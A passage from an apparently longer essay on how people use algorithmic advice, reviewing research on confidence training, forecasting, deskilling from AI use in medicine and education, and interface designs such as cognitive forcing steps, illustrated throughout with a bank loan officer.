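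The bank could obtain some of the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of applicants just above its risk limit. If it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, as assumed earlier, a loan with a 12 per cent risk of default loses $200 on average. A hundred such loans would cost the bank about $20,000, and about 12 borrowers would default. Credit records might also show how some rejected applicants fared with other lenders, although those applicants may have been safer than the rest.

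Some parts of the officer's job are easier to learn. He can check in minutes whether the software misread a tax return, because the return is in the file. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when a professional is skilled at some tasks within a job but not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Training should probably start with tasks like checking the tax return, but include a warning that success at these could make the officer too confident about predicting which owners will recover from a bad year.

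### Feedback on confidence

Feedback about accuracy doesn't necessarily change people's confidence. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, therefore gave people feedback on their confidence itself. Over ten online sessions, 61 people judged which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 75 per cent of the time. In the eight training sessions, one group earned points for confidence that matched its accuracy, and a control group earned points for judging harder images. The first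 group's points depended on this score:

score = 1 − (result − stated probability)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the four ratings count as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A participant who is sure and right scores 1, and one who is sure and wrong scores 0.

The trained group's scores rose, and the control group's fell. The improvement also appeared in a memory test that nobody had trained on. But the trained group had become more confident overall, and this alone can raise the score. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time and always gives a rating of 2 will score 0.64 on average. She would score 0.81 if she always gave a rating of 3 instead, though she still couldn't tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

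Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, given their ability. Efficiency also rose in the trained group, and the team's simulations suggested that a general rise in confidence could not have caused this. The team could not tell whether this gain carried over to the memory test.

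Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that the training had worked. They found that confidence had jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second. Participants began earning points at the start of the second session, and the trained group also received a new definition of the confidence scale. A rating of 1 had meant "very low confidence", which is about a 50 per cent chance of being right on a question with two possible answers. Under the new definition, it meant being certain of having made a mistake. People are rarely certain of that, so they moved to the higher ratings. Rouy and colleagues think this could have raised measured efficiency artificially, because it is easier to use two ratings consistently than four. They found no significant difference between the groups in how efficiency changed from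 the second session to the ninth.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with points and an unchanged scale from the start. Their result was at least five times as likely if the training had no effect on efficiency as if it had one. They call this moderate evidence, but it comes from only 18 people, compared with the earlier experiment's control group rather than a new one. A comparison this small could miss a modest benefit, and other researchers are still looking for one, as in *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making*.

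Better calibration would still help some users. The overconfident User A, for example, only needed to lower her confidence to start asking for help. This correction may not take long. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) improved people's calibration on a memory task by having them make just five predictions and giving them feedback on each. User B's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy, so she would need better sensitivity, an improvement that Rouy and colleagues failed to find.

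### Training forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence that training can improve probability judgements. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran a team in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events. They randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common biases.

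*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first two years both calibration and resolution improved. Resolution is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't, so the forecasters had not just become bolder or more cautious overall.

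The gain is small for any one forecast. A forecaster whose yes-or-no forecasts were each about 39 percentage points from the outcome would have a Brier score of 0.30. A 10 per cent improvement would lower her score to 0.27, or about 37 points from the outcome. Those two points would rarely change a decision about one bakery, but they could justify an hour's training at a bank with thousands of applications near its limit.

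The loan officer could apply the same lessons by starting from the 18 per cent, asking how often businesses recovered after similar floods, and adjusting the figure accordingly. But the forecasters' questions had clear answers and closing dates, and the officer has neither for the applicants he rejects. The experiment compared trained and untrained forecasters, so it doesn't show whether either group could tell when an algorithm was wrong.

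### Seeing one's own case from outside

Karlan and Allen also cite experiments in which people reasoned more wisely after stepping back from their own point of view. In *Boosting Wisdom* (2012), Kross and Grossmann asked job seekers in a recession to think about their career prospects, and voters to think about what would follow if their candidate lost the 2008 US presidential election. Some participants imagined the events from a distance and others from close up. Those who took the distant view more often recognised the limits of their knowledge and accepted that circumstances could change. In the election experiment, they were also more willing to join a bipartisan discussion group.

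Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested a longer exercise in *Training for Wisdom*. For a month, people kept a diary about each day's most important experience, one group in the first person and the other in the third person. By the end, the third-person group reasoned more wisely about conflicts with other people than it had at the start, with more intellectual humility and more attention to other viewpoints. A week-long experiment found a similar effect.

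Willingness to join a discussion group is at least a step towards changed behaviour. The diary experiments mainly measured how people reasoned, so they don't show that anyone handled a conflict better. None of these experiments tested whether people made more accurate judgements. *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* proposes humility, perspective-taking and open-mindedness for decisions under deep uncertainty, but does not test this advice.

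Distance might help the loan officer set aside his liking for the bakery's owner. He could ask himself what he would tell a colleague who had met her and wanted to approve the loan. But he might also become humbler about his own judgment without becoming more critical of the system, and he would then follow more of its recommendations, good and bad.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a more specific exercise, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Before approving the bakery's loan against the system's recommendation, the officer could imagine that the bakery had defaulted. Before rejecting the loan, he could imagine that another bank had made it and been repaid, an outcome his own records would never include.

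### Training people to use advice

General training in confidence or wise reasoning does not teach people about the adviser. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system with the same fault-diagnosing computer aid they would use later. Participants who had experienced occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice.

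Extra checking isn't always worthwhile, so planted errors are more likely to help if they show people both that the aid can fail and where. *Knowing About Knowing* describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that used a brief lesson instead. The lesson taught people that a model may perform worse on some kinds of data than others, and it reduced their over-reliance on the model for data unlike its training data.

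Other tutorials aim to improve people's own answers. Lai and colleagues, for example, taught people patterns that a model had found in its data. Similar lessons could help a radiologist read shadows better, and so better judge the system's mistakes. But if she learned only the patterns that the system relies on, she might start to make the same mistakes, and their disagreements would become less informative.

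The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* explained people's mistakes to them, so it could have improved their logic as well as their self-knowledge. Because it harmed those who had underestimated themselves, trainers should probably give feedback on the person's accuracy and the system's together. For example, an officer who learns that he was right more often than he thought should also see how often the system was right on the same files.

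AI-literacy courses often cover more general matters, such as how language models work and how to write requests. This knowledge may not be enough to protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, chosen at random, three recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

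The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger drop. To measure its benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. A quiz about language models would not be a substitute, and neither would self-ratings of AI understanding, since Fernandes's participants who rated their understanding highly also tended to overestimate their scores.

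### A practice workspace for the loan officer

Karlan and Allen want engineers to build open-ended workspaces where people can practise with an algorithm and make mistakes without harming anyone. They also want psychologists to test whether people use what they learn there in real decisions. They don't design such a workspace, but the evidence on training suggests how one might work for the loan officer.

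The bank could begin with 200 old applications and run them through its current system. It would plant a realistic error in some, such as a nine-month tax return that the software reads as a full year. Others would have a sound score but contain an irrelevant story that might sway the officer. For each file, the officer would first give his own decision and his confidence in it, then see the recommendation and decide again. He could also change the inputs and rerun the system as often as he liked.

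The bank could score a loan officer's decision by checking whether the loan passes the bank's limit after someone has corrected the inputs and added any verified private information. The officer would get the answer immediately, along with the document that settled it. This would let him practise the part of his job that he can learn, although he would not find out whether the corrected estimates were accurate. The bank should not score him mainly on whether the borrower eventually defaulted, since that depends too much on luck.

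After every 50 disagreements with the system, he would see a summary like this invented one.

| Kind of file | Disagreements | Officer right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income fell sharply in one year | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| New customer | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Other | 16 | 7 | 9 |

He was right in 27 of the 50, so the overall figure suggests that he and the system judge about equally well. The breakdown suggests he would do better to trust himself on sharp falls in income and follow the system on the rest, which would have made him right in 33. He should be cautious about this, because the numbers are small. He would rarely get 14 out of 18 right by guessing, but he could easily get 6 out of 16. The bank should give him more files about new customers before telling him that he is bad at judging them.

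The practice files will also give him a false idea of how common errors are. Suppose the bank plants errors in 20 per cent of the files, and the income figure doesn't match the bank statements in 60 per cent of files with an error and 10 per cent of those without. A file with a mismatch then has a 60 per cent chance of containing an error in the workspace, but only about an 11 per cent chance at work if 2 per cent of real files contain errors. At work, he should usually check the figure before he overrides the recommendation. The bank should tell him the real rate and end the course with a set of files that contains errors at that rate.

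A workspace full of difficult files could also lead the officer to underrate his own performance. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, people who received more negative feedback rated their performance lower, although they were just as accurate. The effects of mostly positive and mostly negative feedback differed by 1.77 standard deviations, which is large. The officer should therefore also practise on many ordinary files, and compare his results with those of colleagues who had the same set.

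The bank could test whether the workspace helps by training a random half of its officers in it. The other half would spend the same time on the same files, with only the correct answers as feedback. Three months later, reviewers who don't know which officers had the training would examine a random sample of real applications and count how many bad recommendations each officer overrode and how many good ones. If the training only made officers override the system more often, both counts would rise.

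Real errors may be too rare for this test to show much. Airport security deals with a similar problem by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then telling the screener it was a test. The bank could mix fictional applicants into the officers' daily work, so that no real customer is harmed by a planted error. Some of these applications should contain kinds of error the officers haven't practised on, to show whether they have learned to look for mistakes in general or only for the tax return error.

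### Teaching breadth

The workspace would teach the officer about errors the bank already knows of. To broaden his knowledge, the bank also has to find out what its best officers notice. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers did this with nurses who could tell that a newborn had an infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. By asking about particular cases, the researchers identified the signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature, and turned them into a course for new nurses. Many hospitals adopted the course, but that doesn't show it improved diagnosis.

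In an experiment by Chamberland and colleagues (2015), cited by Karlan and Allen, medical students who studied experts' explanations of their reasoning gained no more than students who gave their own explanations. The bank might therefore do better to have new officers explain each practice file themselves before they see how an experienced colleague handled it.

Rotating through departments would give a loan officer more varied experience, but he might apply old lessons where they don't fit. A few signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who moved from an adult ward could confidently misread them. Likewise, a loan officer who has worked with restaurants might see a bakery waiting for supermarkets to pay and think it is losing customers. Rotation is more likely to help if someone points out which cues change.

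Officers also need some statistics to understand what a score means. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett found that people who had learned about the law of large numbers, by which averages from large samples are more reliable than those from small ones, used it more often in everyday problems. It would help the officer see why three flooded shops that recovered are weak evidence about a fourth. But training doesn't remove faulty intuitions. Kahneman and Klein recall a study in which even people who had written statistics textbooks relied on intuition and misjudged how many participants an experiment needed. The officer should therefore calculate when he can, even if he has passed the course.

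The bank can make part of its ethics training equally concrete. Officers might receive pairs of practice files that differ only in the applicant's name, placed weeks apart so that they don't notice the match. An officer who gave different decisions more often on these pairs than on pairs with the same name would have clear evidence that names were affecting his decisions. Other parts of the training can't be tested this way. Officers can learn what discrimination law requires and how a postcode can stand in for race, but the bank still has to decide how much weight to give an applicant's loss relative to its own.

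### What carries over to other tasks

A bank would like to train its officers once and have them judge every later system better. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* gives some reason for hope, because it found that people whose confidence is informative on one kind of task tend to have informative confidence on others. However, the shared ability explained only part of the differences between people, and the correlation doesn't show that training the ability on one task improves it on another. Tankelevitch and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about how far metacognition is general rather than specific to a subject.

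*Metacognition*, a review of work in neuroscience and education, covers related attempts to train working memory, attention and self-control. Most of the meta-analyses it cites found weak effects that did not last. One found that children improved at the ability they had practised but not at the others, while another suggested that adults might benefit more widely.

Knowledge may also stay tied to the setting in which people learned it. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, but many of them didn't use the idea until the experimenters hinted that the story might help. In a later study,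 Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to make the connection if they had first compared two such stories.

The bank could therefore show officers the misread tax return alongside the child-welfare scores that went wrong because a database returned zeros, and ask what the two have in common. In both, the system calculated correctly from a false input. An officer who has worked that out for himself may be quicker to check the inputs when the bank buys a different system, even if he has never seen that system make a mistake.

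## What routine use of advice does to the user's skill

A bank can lose the benefit of training its loan officers well if their daily work gives them no reason to use what they learned. People develop judgement by making decisions and seeing the results, and an officer who accepts a recommendation without working through the file misses that practice. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand part of their mental work to an external aid. It is often harmless, as when someone writes down a phone number. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work.

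Suppose the officer reads 20 files a day for 220 days a year. Without the system, he thinks through all 4,400 decisions. If he accepts 17 recommendations a day at a glance and thinks through the other three, that falls to 660. How much skill he loses depends on what he would have learned from the other 3,740. He might have learned little from rejections, because he never sees their outcomes. He could lose more skill at checks that give a clear answer, such as comparing an income figure with a tax return.

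### Bainbridge's plant operators

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process industries, where a control system runs a plant and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring the plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the controls may become inexperienced again. That operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual.

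Bainbridge thought that reasoning would suffer too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and operators come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had learned to read families' raw records before the risk tool existed.

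Unlike these operators, a loan officer still decides every file, so he could in principle practise on all of them. Bainbridge thought that a person following a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'", but this is less true of someone who works out an answer before seeing the advice. She also warned that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones. For example, an officer who studies only doubtful files may forget what a healthy bakery's accounts look like.

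### An argument from Aristotle

Some philosophers have extended this worry to moral character. On Aristotle's account, people become generous by repeatedly judging how much to give, to whom and when. For example, someone asked to donate to police officers' orphans has to consider whether the appeal is genuine, what she already gives and which bills are due. Hiring, lending and sentencing offer similar practice in weighing the details of a case. If algorithms take over these judgements, they argue, people will have fewer chances to develop practical wisdom, and may come to judge less well in private life as well as at work. This would be a loss even if the algorithms decided more fairly than people do, because using one's judgement is part of living well.

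Supporters of the argument compare algorithms to strict sentencing rules and cite Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun, and she sentenced him to 11 months instead of the two-year minimum, letting him out during the day to work and support his family. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, she imposed it and then resigned. Her case shows that a skilled judge can find the work intolerable without discretion, but it is not evidence that her skill declined, because she left before that could happen.

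A critic may reply that a virtuous official would hand decisions over to an algorithm that decides better, because applicants' interest in a fair decision outweighs the official's interest in practising. One proposed compromise is to "heed" the algorithm without simply deferring to it. Its proponents imagine a superintelligent adviser with better judgement than any human. The user first reaches her own conclusion, then studies the adviser's answer and reasons. Where their answers differ, she takes seriously that the adviser has better judgement and tries to learn from her mistake. Understanding a correct answer doesn't make it any more correct, but the proponents compare the effort to walking for one's health when driving would be faster.

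A walker who arrives late mostly inconveniences himself, but an officer who studies good advice and then wrongly rejects it harms the applicant. If the adviser is better than he is and he follows it every time they disagree, his decisions will be the same as if he had deferred, so the only benefit of forming his own view is practice. At ten minutes a file, doing this for 20 files would take him more than three hours a day. He would also need reasons he can learn from, and a score of 18 per cent doesn't include any.

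### Factual premises of the argument

Whether people lose practical wisdom in this way depends partly on which judgements they hand over. A loan officer learns little from calculating yet another debt ratio, but he may learn a lot from working out whether a flooded shop will recover.

The effect on skill also depends on what people do with the time they save. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. AI support cut the workload of reading scans by 44 per cent, and the clinics detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The workload figure doesn't show how the radiologists used the saved hours. They might become more skilled if they spent those hours on difficult scans, but they would gain much less if their hospital gave them more routine ones.

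The claim that the decline will spread to private life assumes that practising one kind of judgement improves another. Research on analogies suggests that people often fail to apply a lesson from one setting in another. If so, an officer who stops judging loans will get worse at that, but no worse at deciding what to give to charity. This would also undermine a common reply to the argument, that people can maintain their judgement through hobbies and family life, because these would do little for their lending.

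### Doctors who go back to working without AI

There is little direct evidence on how routine use of algorithmic advice affects the user's skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. The reviewers looked only for negative effects and did not assess the quality of the studies, so the review can't show how common such effects are.

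The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports that, across 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of those done before AI became routine and 22.4 per cent of those done afterwards.

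The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed could look like deskilling. The patients may have differed, for example, especially if doctors chose when to use AI. In a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found polyps in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30 per cent of patients with symptoms. At those rates, overall detection would fall by six points only if the share of surveillance patients fell by more than 20 percentage points, with symptomatic patients taking their place. Researchers would probably notice a shift that big, but smaller changes in patients' ages, the cleanliness of their bowels and the doctors' workload could add up to a similar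 drop.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

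The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but apparently neither lost skill nor learned from the system. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, detection was almost the same before and after the AI phase. Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept over half of the improvement, but the three doctors with the lowest initial detection rates performed 44 per cent of its colonoscopies in the first phase and only 12 per cent in the last.

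The experienced doctors showed no significant decline either, but allowing for chance, their results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. The trial is evidence against a loss as large as the one in the 2025 study, but it can't rule out a loss of four or five percentage points. Ten of the 13 doctors used AI for only about 70 to 110 colonoscopies, and longer use might do more harm. This trial had no comparison group either, so it can't show whether the less experienced doctors would have improved more by practising without AI throughout.

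### Students who practise with a chatbot

School experiments can test more directly whether AI stops people acquiring a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a field experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Students who practised with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice than students without AI, but worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. They did not recognise that their performance had declined. Students whose AI tutor restricted full answers and encouraged hints avoided this loss, but did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

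Most practice conversations with the unrestricted version included at least one request for a solution. A student who reads a solution doesn't have to recall the method or choose the next step, both of which an exam requires. The guarded version left more of that work to the student.

AI can also help people learn. In a randomised trial, Kestin and colleagues (2025, cited by Maier and colleagues) found that students learned more from an AI tutor built on good teaching practice than from an active-learning class. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting found that access to a language model had no effect on learning on average, but students who asked it for solutions understood less and those who asked for explanations understood more. Keener students may be more likely to ask for explanations, so this doesn't prove that asking for them helps. A meta-analysis of programming studies found that generative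 AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned.

The loan officer has less reason than a student to ask for explanations, because his manager wants finished files and he faces no exam. If the bank hired him after it bought the system, he may never learn to assess a business unaided. To detect this, the bank would have to compare him with officers who trained without the system. Comparing his own work before and after he used it would not reveal the problem, because he had no earlier skill to lose.

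### Feedback on how people use a chatbot

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would do more of the work themselves if they could see how much they had handed over to a chatbot. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 704 adults in the UK to five groups. Everyone practised ten fraction problems and then answered six test questions without help. During practice, four of the groups could use a chatbot that offered hints by default and gave the full answer only when asked.

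One of these groups also read a short note after each practice problem. The note described how they had used the chatbot and which parts of the method they had practised themselves, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The researchers designed the notes to avoid telling people to ask for less help. Another group earned points for correct answers: 10 if they had asked for nothing more than hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A further group had both the notes and the points.

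| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and notes | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, notes and points | 10% | 64% |

Among people with the chatbot, the notes reduced the odds of requesting a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right (1.51). Neither result is secure, because the 95 per cent intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 and from 0.98 to 2.33, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Both count as significant because the researchers had planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The odds ratios make the changes sound larger than they were. Requests for full answers fell by about 5 percentage points, and test scores rose by about 5 percentage points, or a third of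 a question on the six-question test.

The notes worked mainly by reducing repeated requests for full answers. With the notes, 38 per cent of people asked for at least one full answer, about the same as the 39 per cent with the chatbot alone. But after asking for one, people with the notes asked again on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without them.

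The points had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. They did reduce overall use of the chatbot, and people may have given up useful hints along with the answers. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might have had a different effect.

People's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well in every group (average AUC 0.70 to 0.76, with no significant differences), and the notes did not make people better at predicting their test scores. So the notes seem to have changed how people controlled their use of the chatbot without improving how well they monitored their own answers. A bank that wants its officers to practise more may therefore not have to improve their self-knowledge first, which is hard to do. But the officers would still need to know when their own judgement is good enough to justify an override.

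However, the test of confidence was weak. Each person gave only six answers, and the researchers had to leave out the 303 of 704 people who got all six right or all six wrong. The test could easily have missed a small improvement.

It is also unclear why scores rose. The notes reduced requests for full answers by less than half a request per person over nine problems, which seems too little extra practice to raise scores by a third of a test question. The notes may also have made people pay more attention to the method, or chance may have exaggerated the gain. People who requested more full answers did score much lower, but they may have been worse at fractions to begin with.

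The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot harmed learning. People who had the chatbot without notes or points scored only three points below those who had no chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the full answer may have discouraged people from seeking it. The test also came right after practice, so it can't show whether anyone kept the skill.

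### When giving up a skill is reasonable

People who routinely use advice can lose a skill, like an endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas without AI than they used to, or never acquire it, like a new loan officer who has never assessed a business unaided. People can reasonably give up other skills. Few loan officers need to work out compound interest by hand, because calculators are cheap and reliable and leave them time for more useful work.

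Whether some loss of skill is acceptable depends on how often doctors work without AI and how much it helps when they have it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, a gain of about 14 points. Suppose that AI always brings this gain, and that regular use lowers detection by six points whenever doctors work without it. Overall detection would still rise if doctors had AI in more than 30 per cent of their colonoscopies (6 ÷ (6 + 14)). If AI brought no gain, as with the experienced doctors in Norway, any loss of skill would make patients worse off.

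This calculation leaves out the user's role as a check on the system. The radiologist who misreads 10 per cent of scans from an old machine can usually trust her own reading when she disagrees with a system that misreads 30 per cent of them. If lack of practice raises her error rate to 30 per cent too, the system is wrong in only half of their disagreements, and she has no reason to trust her reading over the system's. She needs to keep her skill for these scans even if she hardly ever uses it on scans from other machines.

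The loan officer could likewise stop calculating debt ratios by hand without much risk, since the software rarely gets them wrong and a colleague can check them. He should keep reading tax returns, because the system can't detect when it has misread one and nobody else at the bank looks at the file.

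## Interfaces and workflows that support the user's judgement

A bank can ask its loan officers to keep reading tax returns, or it can build that step into their software by hiding the recommendation until the officer enters the income figure from the return. Researchers have tested several designs like this, which change what users see, when they see it, or what they must do before continuing.

### Steps that force reflection

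Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and push people to think about it. Doctors already use some, such as diagnostic checklists and time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions with people who were given AI advice. They suspected that people seldom assess each explanation an AI system gives, and instead form a general idea of how competent the system is.

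The study's 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

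One forcing step made people choose before they saw the suggestion, then let them revise their choice. Another showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button. The third made people wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion immediately and others had no AI. The table shows the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

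| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled people's success on meals where the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the averages imply that success on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent.

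Results for the three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. A 30-second wait would add ten minutes to a loan officer's work over 20 files, while answering first would add the time he takes to judge each file himself. But answering first also gives him practice, and it gives the bank the record it needs to measure how much he relies on the advice.

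*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested showing people only part of an explanation as another way to make them engage. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in a second study, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. A person who sees a full explanation of a path can probably check the answer by adding up the distances, so leaving part of it out removes useful information.

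### Who benefited and who disliked the steps

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. They concluded that the forcing steps mostly helped the half who enjoyed it more. When the AI was wrong, this half found both the right ingredient and its best replacement for 2 per cent of meals without a forcing step and 11 per cent with one. For the other half, the figure rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

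This is weak evidence that the benefit was unequal, because the researchers analysed the halves separately, and a significant gain in one half doesn't show that it gained more than the other. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, the two halves gained almost equally, one rising from 8 to 29 per cent and the other from 9 to 26 per cent.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants, on average, slightly disliked the forcing designs. Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave these designs 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be chance. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy mental effort, who rated the forcing designs 3.44 against 3.75 for the others and trusted the AI less when using them. Yet these people needed the forcing designs. When they saw suggestions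 immediately, they picked the AI's wrong ingredient 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other half of participants, who made more mistakes of their own.

An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM expects professionals in fields such as medicine to tolerate more friction than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems. A loan officer can't abandon his bank's software, but he can type in any answer to get to the recommendation. A forcing step wastes time if people satisfy it with a random guess. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using these steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also give people less reason to evade them.

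### Advice shown only when it is likely to help

Software can also sometimes withhold advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had people estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. After each estimate, a program determined whether to show the person an algorithm's estimate, based on both estimates and the defendant's details (excluding race and gender).

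The researchers trained the program on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labelled each estimate by whether the algorithm had come closer to the outcome than the person had, counting a violation as 100 per cent and no violation as 0. They then assigned 1,096 new participants to five conditions, with 50 defendants each. The scores below are 1 minus the error and 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

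| When the advice appeared | Score (error) | Score (squared error) | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random, in about a third of cases | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the program chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever the algorithm really was closer to the outcome | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |
| *Algorithm alone* | *0.60* | *0.80* | – |

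The program showed advice in 37 per cent of cases, and its choice to show or withhold it was right 74 per cent of the time. People who saw only the advice it selected were significantly more accurate than people who always saw advice. They scored better than the algorithm on one measure and worse on the other. The row above the algorithm's gives an upper limit that no real program could reach, because it depends on knowing what each defendant went on to do.

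People adopted advice far more readily when they saw it less often. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, and they also found it within the random condition, where people who happened to receive less advice followed it more. Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing any advice, so the low uptake among people who always saw it can't be due only to sticking with a first answer. But people adopted randomly chosen advice almost as often as well-chosen advice, so the improvement came mainly from the program's selection, and the participants may have been no better at judging the advice they saw.

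The researchers' training method probably also biased the program towards low estimates. Suppose a defendant has a 30 per cent risk of violating their terms, and the algorithm estimates this correctly. If a user says 50 per cent, the algorithm will be closer to the outcome 70 per cent of the time, because most such defendants don't violate their terms. If she says 10 per cent, her estimate will be closer 70 per cent of the time, even though it is too low. A program that learns from such comparisons will correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low.

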